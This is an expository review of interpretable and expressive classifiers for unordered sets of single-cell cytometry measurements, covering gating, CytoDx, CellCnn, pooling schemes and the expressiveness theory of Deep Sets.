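# Expressiveness and interpretability in classifiers of unordered sets of measurements

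## Sets of measurements, and what makes a classifier of them interpretable

A set classifier takes an unordered collection of measurement vectors and returns one label for the whole collection. The vectors might describe the cells in a tube of blood, the patches of a scanned pathology slide, or the points that a laser scanner records on the surface of a chair. Each vector is an element, and each labelled collection is a sample. Much of the research on these models is known as multiple-instance learning, where elements are called instances and samples are called bags. The problem is awkward because the individual elements have no labels.

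Cytometry, the measurement of single cells, is the main case here. Laboratory staff stain the cells with antibodies, each of which binds to one protein and carries a fluorescent dye. A flow cytometer then sends the cells one by one past lasers, and the brightness of each colour indicates how much of the corresponding protein the cell has. A mass cytometer also measures proteins, but uses heavy-metal isotopes instead of dyes. *Transparent Single-Cell Set Classification with Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Shan, Ranek and colleagues, 2022) gives 10 to 45 proteins ("markers") per cell as the usual range. Newer panels go a little higher. *Spectral flow cytometry for high-dimensional immune profiling* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about 8 to 20 markers for routine flow cytometry and 30 to 50 or more for the most advanced instruments.

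One example comes from acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Early treatment depends partly on whether the patient has certain mutations, including *NPM1* and *FLT3*-ITD. The genetic test can take weeks, but hospitals already run cytometry within hours of admission. Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Instance Learning Enables Early Prediction of Key Molecular Alterations*, therefore tried to predict the mutations from the cytometry. Each patient's bone marrow went into three tubes with 10 or 12 markers per tube, and a tube yielded about 17,000 to 930,000 recorded events, most of them cells. The patient has only one label per mutation, present or absent, for all those measurements.

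### Why the cells do not fit an ordinary classifier

Logistic regression, random forests and most other standard classifiers need a single vector of fixed length, in which each position always represents the same quantity. A sample is instead a set X = {x₁, …, xₙ}, where each xᵢ is a list of d marker values and n varies from sample to sample. Joining the lists end to end gives a single vector, but its length, n × d, varies with n.

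Vector length is the smaller problem. With 12 markers, the smallest tube in the leukaemia study would give a vector of about 207,000 numbers and the largest about 11 million. An analyst can avoid this difference by drawing the same number of cells from every tube, and Legrand and colleagues draw 10,000.

Order is harder to deal with. Suppose there is one marker and two cells, with values 3 and 5, and a linear classifier has learned a weight of 1 for the first position and 2 for the second. The output is 1·3 + 2·5 = 13 if the cell with value 3 comes first, and 1·5 + 2·3 = 11 if the other cell does. The score changes even though the blood is the same, because the weights are tied to positions and the order of the cells is arbitrary.

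The classifier must be permutation invariant, meaning that reordering the elements leaves its output unchanged, so f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three ways to achieve this. The first is to sort the elements before joining them, but this favours functions that happen to suit the chosen order, and cells with 12 markers have no natural order. The second is to train an ordinary model on many shuffled copies of each sample, but this makes it only approximately invariant, and covering every ordering is impractical because even ten cells have 3,628,800. The third is to build the invariance into the model by merging the elements with an operation that gives the same result in any order, such as a sum or a maximum.

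Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Sets* that building invariance to order into a model can help it generalise. They trained models to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on collections of up to 100. The model that summed over the elements generalised much better than two recurrent networks, which process the digits as a sequence. Adding digits is the ideal task for a model that contains a sum, so the size of the advantage will not carry over to blood samples.

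### Gating, clustering and counting

Immunologists avoided the problem long before these networks existed. They sort the cells into types, count the cells of each type, and give the counts to a standard classifier.

*ConvexGating infers gating strategies from clusters in single cell cytometry data* (Friedrich, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes manual gating, the traditional method of sorting cells. An analyst plots two markers against each other, draws a boundary (the gate) around the cells of interest, then plots two more markers for the cells inside the gate, and so on. To isolate non-classical monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, the analyst would discard cells with the markers CD19 and CD20, keep those with HLA-DR, and from these select the ones high in CD16 and low in CD14.

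Manual gating uses what biologists already know, and anyone can inspect the gates afterwards, but the gates depend on who draws them. Friedrich and colleagues had seven operators gate the same blood samples, measured with a panel of 27 markers, and received nine sets of gates. Even on the crude first step of separating intact cells from debris, two of the nine were stricter than the rest. Finer distinctions depend more on the operator's judgment. For example, CD14 falls and CD16 rises gradually across the monocyte subtypes, so there is no gap to mark where one subtype ends and the next begins.

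Clustering algorithms replace the hand-drawn gates by grouping cells that are similar across all markers at once. With either method, each sample then becomes a short list of numbers, typically the proportion of its cells in each group and perhaps the median level of some marker within the group. The list has the same length and order for every sample.

Prediction from such lists is highly intuitive, as Hu, Bhattacharya and Butte (2022) say in *Application of Machine Learning for Cytometry Data*, because a doctor can follow "more cells of this type, higher risk" without training in statistics. Their objections concern the steps before classification. The grouping step ignores the label, so it can merge a rare but important population into a larger group. Summary numbers drop the correlations between markers and the spread of values within a group. All samples must go through the same grouping,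 which makes the result sensitive to differences between laboratory batches. Some changes, such as a gradual rise of the protein CTLA-4 on T cells under stronger stimulation, never produce a separate group. Pathan, Shifat-E-Rabbi and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *FlowLOT*, raise much the same objection about gradual changes and changes in the shape of a population.

Shan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it uses only the proportions of cells in each cluster. Their task was to tell which of two HIV proteins had stimulated each of 96 samples of T cells. A linear model on the proportions of cells in ten clusters got 79% right, and a model that scores cells individually got 91%. Ten clusters is a coarse division, though, and a finer one might have narrowed the gap.

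### Encoder, pooling and readout

Nearly all the classifiers in this field, including the count-based ones, fit one formula:

f(X) = ρ( pool{ φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) } )

The model applies the encoder φ to each element separately. Pooling combines the encoded elements into one summary of fixed size, usually by a mean, sum or maximum, and the readout ρ turns that summary into a prediction. Because the model applies the same φ to every element and pooling ignores order, the model is permutation invariant for any φ and ρ, and it accepts samples of any size.

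Legrand and colleagues compared two classifiers that differ mainly in where the complicated part sits. One is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about marker levels, which gives every cell a mutation probability. The other is a deep convolutional network. Set beside cluster counting, they look like this:

| Method | Encoder φ | Pooling | Readout ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and counting | A list with 1 for the cell's own cluster and 0 for all others | Mean, which gives the proportions | Often a linear model |
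| Decision tree (Legrand and colleagues) | A mutation probability for the cell | Mean | None, apart from a threshold |
| Deep network (Legrand and colleagues) | A learned vector for the cell | Mean | Further network layers |

In cross-validation on just under 200 patients, the tree did about as well as the network. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the mutation above a random patient without it. For *NPM1* it was 0.96 for the tree and 0.94 for the network, and for *FLT3*-ITD it was 0.86 for the tree and 0.80 for the network. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few patients the comparison could easily have missed a modest real difference in either direction.

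### Expressiveness

A model's expressiveness is how large a class of functions from sets to outputs it can represent. The encoder φ limits it. For example, suppose one marker is measured in two samples, {0, 2} and {1, 1}, and the pooling is a mean. If φ(x) = x, both samples have the summary 1, and no readout can separate them, however deep it is. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the summaries are (1, 2) and (1, 1), which even a linear readout can separate.

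A more expressive model is not necessarily more accurate, because a model that can represent the right function can also represent many wrong ones that fit the training data. Cytometry studies often have only dozens or hundreds of labelled samples with which to tell these functions apart.

### What "interpretable" means

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what counts as readable depends on the domain. For set classifiers, it is enough to distinguish inherent interpretability from post hoc explanation. A model is inherently interpretable if a person can read its own computation as the explanation, without a second method. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and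 Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) divides the field in the same way, between designing a model and analysing an existing one.

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to the model they explain. An explanation that matched the model's computation exactly would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. When an explanation matches only 90% of the time, the user does not know when it is wrong. This is a strong argument against approximating a whole black box with a simpler model, but it is weaker against methods that only probe the model, for instance by deleting an element and running the classifier again. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) points out that sets suit such probing unusually well, because a set classifier accepts samples of any size and the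 deleted element needs no made-up replacement.

Many inherently interpretable set classifiers rely on per-element contributions, which are the amounts each element adds to the model's output and which sum or average to that output. If each contribution depends on one element alone, the model is an additive set classifier. Javed, Juyal and colleagues build one for pathology slides in *Additive MIL*. Every patch receives a positive or negative number for each possible diagnosis, and these numbers sum exactly to the model's score for that diagnosis. The final step converts this score into a probability, and the contributions do not sum to that probability.

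Even when contributions are exact, readers may have different questions about a prediction. A haematologist may want to know which cells mattered, and whether they counted for or against the mutation. A signed contribution for each cell answers both questions, at least about how the model reached its prediction.

She may also want to know why a cell got its score. She can read the reason from the decision tree. For *NPM1*, the tree's high-scoring cells have the marker CD33 and lack CD34, which agrees with what haematologists already knew. A deep encoder also scores each cell, but she can't read how it got the score. In Rudin's example from image classification, the highlighted regions that supposedly explained the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as those for "transverse flute", so they showed where the evidence was but not how the model used it.

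Interpreting a classifier also requires knowing how its scores combine, which is easy to overlook. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, imagine a model with one part that computes a risk from age and another that computes a risk from blood pressure. We could understand both parts completely and still not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. A set classifier that uses mean pooling with no further readout simply averages the cells' scores. If network layers follow the pooling, the effect of one cell can depend on all the others in the tube.

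Merry and colleagues caution that a model with a simple form is not necessarily readable, since a very large regression may be impossible for anyone to understand. By the same reasoning, 900,000 exact cell scores are not an explanation until somebody groups or selects them. They also caution that a perfectly explainable model can still be wrong about the world.

### A toy sample

Suppose that cells come in only three kinds: type A, type B and "other". Because order is irrelevant, the proportions p(A), p(B) and p(other), together with the number of cells, describe a sample completely. Let the encoder give each cell a score that depends only on its type, with s(A) = +3, s(B) = −2 and s(other) = 0. Positive scores point towards illness. Pooling is the mean and there is no further readout, so

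f = p(A)·s(A) + p(B)·s(B) + p(other)·s(other).

If a sample of 1,000 cells contains 200 A cells, 100 B cells and 700 others, the classifier outputs 0.2·3 + 0.1·(−2) + 0.7·0 = 0.4. With a threshold of zero, it labels the patient ill. If the output is the log-odds of illness, the probability of illness is 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60.

Every step of the computation can be inspected. The A cells together add 0.6 to the output and the B cells subtract 0.2. A single A cell contributes 3/1,000 = 0.003. Deleting a cell and running the model again can give a slightly different figure from the cell's contribution, even in a model this simple, because the mean is then taken over fewer cells. Deleting an A cell leaves a mean of 397/999, a drop of about 0.0026. Deleting an "other" cell, whose score is zero, raises the output by 0.0004.

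The toy example also shows that averaging can hide differences in composition between samples. A sample with 40% A, 40% B and 20% other has an output of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, the same as the first sample, though the two would look very different under the microscope.

Researchers disagree about how much such losses matter in practice. Shan and colleagues hold that CytoDx and CellCnn, two models with a single layer before pooling, gain readability by giving up expressive power, and that the deep network CytoSet is accurate but opaque. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary, but her evidence comes mostly from tables with a fixed set of meaningful columns, and a tube of cells is not such a table. Can a classifier that scores each element separately, then adds or averages the scores, be as accurate as a deep network that can combine elements in more complicated ways? Where it can,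 do the scores tell a doctor or a biologist enough to explain the prediction?

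## Classifiers with a single layer before pooling

Shan and colleagues consider two models, CytoDx and CellCnn, readable but limited, because each applies only one layer to a cell before pooling. That layer computes a weighted sum of the cell's marker values. How much this limits the models depends on what happens to the weighted sum before pooling and on the kind of pooling.

### CytoDx: two regressions with a mean between them

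Zicheng Hu and colleagues published CytoDx in 2019. According to the software's guide, *Introduction to CytoDx*, a linear statistical model first predicts the outcome from each cell separately. The software then averages these predictions within each sample, and a second model uses the average to predict the patient's outcome.

To train the first model, the software puts the cells of all training samples into one table, with each cell carrying the label of its patient. For a yes-or-no outcome the model is an ordinary logistic regression. It gives a cell with marker values x the probability

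p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here w contains one weight per marker and b is a constant. The second model is another logistic regression whose only input is the sample's mean probability p̄.

Many of the cell labels are wrong in a sense, since a leukaemia patient's healthy cells are also labelled leukaemic. The method can still work. Suppose that type A cells make up 20% of the cells in ill patients and 5% in healthy people, and that both groups contribute the same number of cells. Of every 25 A cells, 20 come from ill patients, so a well-fitted model gives an A cell a 0.8 probability of being labelled leukaemic. Any other cell gets 80/175, or about 0.46. These probabilities average 0.526 in a typical sample from an ill patient and 0.474 in one from a healthy person. The gap is small because most cells carry little information, but the second regression scales it up into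 a usable prediction.

A difference in rare cells is harder to detect. If type A makes up 0.1% of the cells in ill patients and never occurs in healthy people, the two averages are about 0.5003 and 0.4998. Ordinary variation between patients would easily hide a gap that small.

CytoDx is an additive set classifier, at least in this basic form. The second regression computes the log-odds a + c·p̄, which equals the mean over all cells of a + c·p(xᵢ). Each cell therefore has an exact contribution that depends only on its own markers.

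### A linear score keeps only the marker averages

If the model averaged the weighted sums themselves, without the function σ, almost everything about the individual cells would disappear:

(1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ + b) = w·x̄ + b,

where x̄ is the list of marker averages for the sample. Two samples with the same averages get the same output, whatever cells they contain and however deep the readout is. Additional linear filters don't help, since each one produces another weighted sum of the same averages.

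Suppose the cells in two samples, P and Q, are measured on two markers. In P, half the cells are high on both markers, (2, 2), and half are low on both, (0, 0). In Q, half are (2, 0) and half are (0, 2). Each marker, taken alone, has the same distribution in both samples, with an average of 1. An immunologist would still consider the samples completely different, because only P has a population that carries both markers.

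| What the model computes | Sample P | Sample Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of σ(x₁ + x₂ − 3) | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the product x₁·x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum of x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 2 |

Applying any nonlinear function to the weighted sum before taking the mean can separate the two samples. Adding a nonlinear feature such as the product, or replacing the mean with a maximum, can also separate them.

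CytoDx has such a nonlinearity by default. Its manual, *Package 'CytoDx'* (Hu, 2024), lists two types of cell-level prediction. "Response", the default, averages the probabilities p(x), and "link" averages the raw weighted sums. With "link", a CytoDx model on plain marker values is a regression on marker averages. The same is true of any CytoDx model for a continuous outcome, because the two options are then identical.

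The default may help less than it appears to in the table. The function σ is nearly linear around zero, where σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. At t = 0.5, for example, the exact value is 0.622 and the linear approximation gives 0.625. When most cells look alike in ill and healthy people, most of the fitted probabilities stay near one half, so averaging them is not very different from averaging the markers.

The guide's worked example uses seven measurements per cell and adds all 21 pairwise products, so the linear model can use combinations such as "high on both". It also replaces each value with its percentile rank among the cells of the same sample, to reduce differences between laboratory batches.

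Ranking has a drawback that the guide does not discuss. Apart from ties, the percentile ranks of any marker run evenly from near 0 to 1 in every sample, so their average is always about one half, and a purely linear score on ranks would give every sample the same output. Ranking preserves only how markers vary together across cells, which the products and the function σ can detect. The model could not detect a rise in the share of cells with CD34 from 5% to 40% if the pattern of ranks otherwise stayed the same. Leukaemia changes several markers together, so a model can still work on ranks. The guide's model classified all its test samples correctly after training on five leukaemia patients and five controls, but this demonstration for users of the software is too small to establish much about accuracy.

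Ranking also weakens the claim that a cell's contribution depends only on that cell. A cell's rank depends on the other cells in the tube, so its score would change if those cells were different.

To find out which cells matter, the guide fits a decision tree that predicts the cell scores from the original, unranked markers. The tree gives rules like those an analyst would use for gating. It is a post hoc explanation by the definition used earlier, even though the model it explains is a plain regression. The tree is needed because few people could identify a cell type from 28 weights for ranks and products of ranks.

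### CellCnn: learned filters

CytoDx fits its cell model before pooling. *Sensitive detection of rare disease-associated cell subsets via representation learning* (Arvaniti and Claassen, 2017) introduced CellCnn, which instead trains all its parts together, so errors in predicting the sample's label directly affect how the model scores cells.

CellCnn is a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, in which small filters respond to patterns in patches of the picture. In CellCnn, each "patch" is one cell, and a filter is a list of weights, one per marker. Filter j's response to a cell with marker profile x is wⱼ·x, which is large when the profile matches the weights. The network pools each filter's responses over all the cells into one number, hⱼ. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of these numbers, Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + c, and applies a softmax, which converts class scores into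 probabilities, or a hyperbolic tangent when the outcome is a continuous quantity such as survival time.

The model is small, with 50 filter weights and a handful of others when it uses five filters and ten markers. To obtain more training examples, Arvaniti and Claassen repeatedly draw random subsets of cells from each sample and give each subset that sample's label. In one experiment they drew 200 subsets of 3,000 cells per donor. This resampling helps the optimisation but does not increase the number of patients.

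### What mean, maximum and top-k pooling detect

Suppose a filter outputs 1 for one rare cell type and 0 for all others, and a subset has 3,000 cells. Top-k pooling averages only the k highest outputs, and here k is 1% of the cells, or 30.

| Rare cells among 3,000 | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.8 |
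| 600 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean measures frequency, so it is suitable when a common population grows or shrinks, but a rare population hardly affects it. If the other 2,976 cells responded with 0.01 instead of 0, perhaps because of a slightly brighter stain, they would contribute more to the mean than the 24 rare cells.

The maximum measures whether a type of cell is present, and it cannot distinguish one rare cell from 600 of them. A single cell is enough to raise it fully, so it is sensitive to extremely rare cells, but also to a single artefact, such as two cells stuck together.

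Top-k pooling measures frequency within a narrow range. It distinguishes 6 rare cells from 24 much more clearly than the mean does, but it saturates above 30 cells.

Arvaniti and Claassen chose the pooling separately for each data set. They used the mean for HIV patients, where they found cell frequencies most informative, and the maximum for stimulated blood cells and leukaemia, where presence seemed to matter most. For a rare population linked to a viral infection, they averaged the top 1%. These choices are sensible, but they require knowing or discovering which kind of difference to look for, and a comparison with a method that lacks this freedom slightly favours CellCnn.

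Pooling also can't detect a cell that is missing from the subset. A cell population with a frequency of 0.1% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 randomly drawn cells, but at 0.01% the chance is 26%. For populations below 0.1%, Arvaniti and Claassen therefore drew half of each subset at random and the other half from cells with high "outlierness", meaning cells far from their nearest neighbours in the healthy control samples. CellCnn's results on the rarest cells depend partly on this separate outlier detector.

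### When CellCnn is a mean of cell scores

The article defines a filter's response as a weighted sum and mentions no nonlinear step before pooling. Taken literally, this would make CellCnn with mean pooling a regression on marker averages, with the same limitations as in the P and Q example. But Arvaniti and Claassen also write that mean pooling approximates the frequency of the cells that respond strongly. That description fits only if something suppresses the weak responses first. Otherwise, a slight shift in every cell could raise the mean as much as a new population does. Convolutional networks commonly suppress weak responses with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

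Write g for whatever function acts on the weighted sum, ReLU or none. With mean pooling, the output before the final function is

Σⱼ vⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ g(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ) + c = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ), where s(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ g(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The sums over cells and filters can be swapped, so the class score is a mean of per-cell scores s for any g. Mean-pooled CellCnn is therefore an additive set classifier in which each cell's contribution to the class score is exact, a property that Shan and colleagues claim for their own kernel-based model. If g is the identity, s is linear and the class score depends only on the average of each marker. If g is ReLU, the number of filters limits how complex s can be.

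A single ReLU filter ignores every cell on one side of a flat boundary in marker space and responds more and more strongly on the other side. This is suitable for a population at the edge of the space, such as cells with very high CD34. A population with a middling level of some marker x is harder. The score

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

rises from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 2, then returns to 0 at x = 3 and stays there. It uses three filters to pick out a band on one marker. CellCnn's experiments used between 2 and 20 filters in total. In principle, one layer with enough ReLU filters can approximate any continuous score function over a bounded range of marker values. With ReLU, then, Shan and colleagues' complaint about the single layer is really a complaint about its width.

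Maximum pooling is not additive. Only one cell per filter determines the output, and which cell that is depends on all the others. If the two highest responses are 5.0 and 4.9, the top cell seems to be responsible for all 5.0, yet deleting it lowers the pooled value by only 0.1. Top-k pooling uses more cells, but which ones it uses still depends on the others. Of Arvaniti and Claassen's main experiments, only the one on HIV used the mean over all cells, so only that model has contributions in the strict sense. Even there, the final prediction came from an ensemble of five networks, each with its own hyperbolic tangent at the end.

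### Reading a filter

Arvaniti and Claassen caution that CellCnn's filter weights might not be sufficient to define the cells involved. For example, a filter with weights (2, 1) gives the response 6 to both a cell with marker values (3, 0) and a cell with marker values (1, 4). The weights show what raises the response, but not which combinations of markers occur among the cells that respond.

They therefore use the filter to select cells, then describe the selected cells:

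1. Compute the filter's response to every cell and keep the cells above half of the maximum response.
2. Group these cells by density with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, in case the filter has selected several cell types at once.
3. For each group and each marker, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the marker's cumulative distribution in the group and in all cells.

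If 90% of the cells in a group exceed some level of the marker CD57 and only 15% of all cells do, the statistic for CD57 is at least 0.75. The statistic has no sign, so a reader also needs the histograms to know whether the group's CD57 levels are high or low.

Arvaniti and Claassen tried this on blood cells exposed to GM-CSF, a signalling protein that acts on particular immune cells. The network received 14 markers from inside the cells and learned to tell stimulated samples from unstimulated ones. One filter was associated with stimulation, and its high-responding cells fell into two groups, monocytes and dendritic cells, the types that should respond to GM-CSF. Both had high levels of pStat5, as expected. The evidence is fairly convincing because the network was not given the surface markers that identify cell types, so it could not simply have learned to recognise monocytes by them.

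The half-maximum cutoff is a convention, and a single outlier can distort it. If genuine cells have responses of up to 4, the cutoff is 2. One artefact with a response of 10 raises the cutoff to 5, which excludes every genuine cell. A version of the software on GitHub lets users redraw the plots with other cutoffs without retraining the model, so the reported cell population depends on the chosen cutoff as well as on the trained network.

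CellCnn can report p-values for whether the cell populations it selects differ in frequency between the groups of patients. A workflow guide on Bioconductor, a repository of software for biologists, warns that this may use the data twice, first to discover a population and then to test it. The concern is serious for CellCnn because the network is trained to find cells that differ between the groups, so some difference will tend to appear in the training samples even if there is none in the wider population of patients. Testing on new patients avoids the problem.

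Opinions differ on whether CellCnn is interpretable. *Application of Machine Learning for Cytometry Data*, the review by Hu and colleagues, states that neural networks on single cells do not directly identify the relevant cell types and need follow-up analysis. *Conditional Similarity Triplets Enable Covariate-Informed Representations of Single-Cell Data* (2024) lists CellCnn among methods that lack biological interpretability. Shan and colleagues, however, say that its single layer helps people interpret it. The disagreement is partly about what needs interpreting. A person can follow CellCnn's arithmetic from marker values to output without a second method, but naming a cell type requires the selection, clustering and comparison that come afterwards. Given the result with GM-CSF, it seems too strong to say that CellCnn lacks biological interpretability.

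### How well CellCnn found the relevant cells

Arvaniti and Claassen compared their classifier mainly with Citrus, a method from 2014. Citrus builds a hierarchy of clusters from the cells of all samples and keeps those above a minimum size. It then fits a regression to the clusters' abundances or medians, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. To catch rare cells, the user has to allow very small clusters, which produces thousands of mostly irrelevant features and increases the risk of overfitting.

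The largest experiment used T cells from 383 people with HIV. Flow cytometry measured ten markers per cell, and the data also included how long each person remained free of AIDS. Arvaniti and Claassen trained CellCnn on 256 people and used it to divide the other 127 into a high-risk and a low-risk half. A log-rank test, which checks whether two groups' survival curves differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.003 for CellCnn and 0.030 for Citrus.

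CellCnn and Citrus both separated the groups on a single division of the patients, and Arvaniti and Claassen describe the two methods' accuracy as comparable. CellCnn's smaller p-value does not show that it predicted significantly better. Both methods identified the same populations as most strongly associated with survival. The cells CellCnn selected either had high levels of Ki67, a sign of cell division, or were naive T cells, which have not yet encountered their target. Earlier studies had linked both to AIDS-free survival. CellCnn's clearest advantage was computing time, as it took an hour on one laptop core while Citrus took three days on 24 cores.

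In this experiment, a linear encoder would have reduced the model to ten marker averages. Arvaniti and Claassen do not report how a regression on those averages performs here, so it is unclear how much the individual cells contributed.

**Cytomegalovirus.** The next task was to identify people with a past cytomegalovirus (CMV) infection, which is common and leaves a lasting trace in natural killer (NK) cells. The data were mass cytometry measurements of 36 markers in 20 donors, 9 with a past infection and 11 without. Arvaniti and Claassen randomly split the donors 100 times into 14 for training and 6 for testing.

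In 81 of the 100 runs, CellCnn selected the same rare population, which made up under 1% of cells. These were NK cells with the markers NKG2C and CD57, a "memory-like" type that the original study of these donors had also described. Citrus did not find this population. On the test donors, CellCnn had a median area under the ROC curve of 1, a perfect ranking, and Citrus did worse.

The 100 runs reuse the same 20 people, so 81 out of 100 measures how stable the method is on these donors, not how often it would succeed on new ones. Each test set has two infected and four uninfected donors, so a perfect ranking means ordering eight infected-uninfected pairs correctly. Arvaniti and Claassen also left out a twenty-first donor, who was classed as an outlier in the original study for the abundance of memory-like NK cells. They disclose the exclusion, but these are the cells the classifier was supposed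 to find.

**Leukaemia.** After treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, a few leukaemic cells ("blasts") may survive among hundreds of thousands of healthy ones. Arvaniti and Claassen simulated this by adding measurements of patients' blasts to measurements of healthy bone marrow. The mixtures contained 500, 250 or 50 blasts per 500,000 cells (0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01%). CellCnn, with maximum pooling and 20 filters, had to distinguish healthy marrow from two genetic subtypes of the disease.

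CellCnn found the blasts in test patients when they made up 0.1% of cells, and its precision in picking out individual blasts stayed largely unchanged down to 0.01%. Citrus, single-marker cutoffs and the outlier detector on its own all did worse. So did a logistic regression that gave each cell its sample's label, as the earlier arithmetic on rare cells suggests it would. This regression is essentially the first stage of CytoDx, though Arvaniti and Claassen did not run CytoDx itself. In a separate test that used blasts from the same patient for training and testing, CellCnn recovered them at 0.005%.

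The selected cells also made biological sense. Blasts of one subtype had the markers CD7, CD38 and CD117, and blasts of the other had CD15 and an intermediate level of CD38, which agrees with the study that produced the data.

These results come from very few people. The training blasts came from one patient per subtype. Of the 26 test samples, two were healthy marrow from two donors, and the other 24 mixed the same donors' marrow with blasts from four patients. Arvaniti and Claassen considered this too little data to measure how accurately CellCnn diagnoses new samples. Instead they plotted each sample by the average of its 30 highest cell responses to each of two filters, and found that the three classes separated clearly. The mixing may also have made the task easier than clinical diagnosis. Blasts and healthy cells came from different people's samples, so any technical difference between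 the measurements could have helped distinguish the blasts. However, a filter that relied on a quirk of one training patient's sample would probably have failed on the test patients.

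## Deep permutation-invariant networks

With mean pooling, CellCnn's output is always an average of cell scores, and the number of filters limits how complicated those scores can be. Deep permutation-invariant networks remove both restrictions. Their several layers before pooling can compute more complicated scores. Their several layers after pooling can compare or multiply the pooled quantities instead of just adding them. Many also let the cells influence one another before pooling. These networks are hard to interpret mainly because one cell's effect on the output depends on the other cells, which can happen even in a very small network.

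### Deep Sets

Most later designs descend from Deep Sets, which Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017. The model is

f(X) = ρ( Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) ),

where the encoder φ and the readout ρ are both neural networks. The encoder might turn a cell's marker values into a vector of 128 learned numbers, and the model adds these vectors position by position. A sum grows with the number of cells and a mean does not, but if the analyst draws equally many cells from every sample, the two differ only by a constant factor.

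The extra encoder layers mostly reduce the number of filters needed per layer, because one layer with enough ReLU filters can already approximate any continuous cell score. Depth also causes problems in training. *Set Norm and Equivariant Skip Connections* (2022) reports vanishing gradients in Deep Sets, meaning that the training signal fades as it passes back to the early layers. The readout changes the model more than the extra layers do, because it lets the model respond to relations between pooled quantities, such as an excess of one cell type over another.

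This flexibility requires more training data. In one experiment, Zaheer and colleagues trained Deep Sets to estimate statistics such as entropy from sets of 300 to 500 random points. A kernel method had lower error when there were few training sets, but Deep Sets did better on high-dimensional problems when there were many. The number of training sets in most cytometry studies is at the low end of the range they tested.

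### The theorem and its conditions

Any model of the form ρ(Σφ(x)) ignores order. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every function of sets that ignores order has this form, for some φ and ρ, if the elements come from a countable universe. A universe is countable if all its elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The proof encodes the whole set as a single number. Let φ map element number k to 4^(−k). If type A is number 1, type B number 2 and "other" number 3, their codes are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. The set {A, other} sums to 17/64, which is 0.101 in base 4. The digits show that elements 1 and 3 are present and element 2 is absent, so the readout can recover the set and compute any function of it.

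A cytometer records digitised values, so strictly speaking the theorem applies to it. But if each of 12 markers has 1,024 possible levels, there are about 10³⁶ possible cells, each needing its own base-4 digit, and a double-precision number holds only about 26. Repeated elements are also a problem, because four B cells have the same sum as one A cell. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, repair the proof for repeated elements, but their main objection is that the construction is highly discontinuous. The readout has to respond to vanishingly small changes in its input, and a neural network with the usual activation functions can only compute continuous functions.

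For real-valued elements, Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size M. Their proof uses continuous functions, with the encoder φ(x) = (1, x, x², …, x^M). For two elements a and b, the sums S₁ = a + b and S₂ = a² + b² determine the product, ab = (S₁² − S₂)/2. A sum and a product identify two numbers up to order, so adding x² to the encoder was enough to separate {0, 2} from {1, 1}. The same idea works for any M, using powers up to x^M.

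### How long the summary has to be

The power construction needs M + 1 pooled numbers for a set of M numbers. Wagstaff and colleagues reduced this to M, showed that M pooled numbers also suffice for smaller sets, and proved that some continuous functions need at least M.

Their proof considers a model that computes the maximum exactly, for sets of every size up to M, by summing encodings. If two sets of M numbers have the same sum of encodings, the model gives them the same output, so they have the same largest element. Subtracting that element's encoding from both sums leaves equal sums for the remaining elements, so the second-largest elements also agree, and so on down to the smallest. The sum therefore determines the entire set. A set of M numbers can vary in M independent directions, and no continuous function can map M dimensions to fewer without giving two different sets the same sum.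 The sum must therefore have at least M dimensions.

It is natural to hope that an approximation would need fewer numbers, and for the maximum it does. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, give a formula with a single pooled number:

max(X) ≈ (1/a) · log Σᵢ exp(a·xᵢ).

The error is at most log(M)/a, or about 0.09 with 10,000 cells and a = 100. However, for a cell with a marker value of 5, the encoder would have to output e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, which is far too large for the single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use. Some other functions have no such approximation, such as the one that sorts the elements from largest to smallest and computes first − second + third − fourth and so on. If the summary is even one number too short, the worst-case error on this function is as bad as that of a model that always gives the same output.

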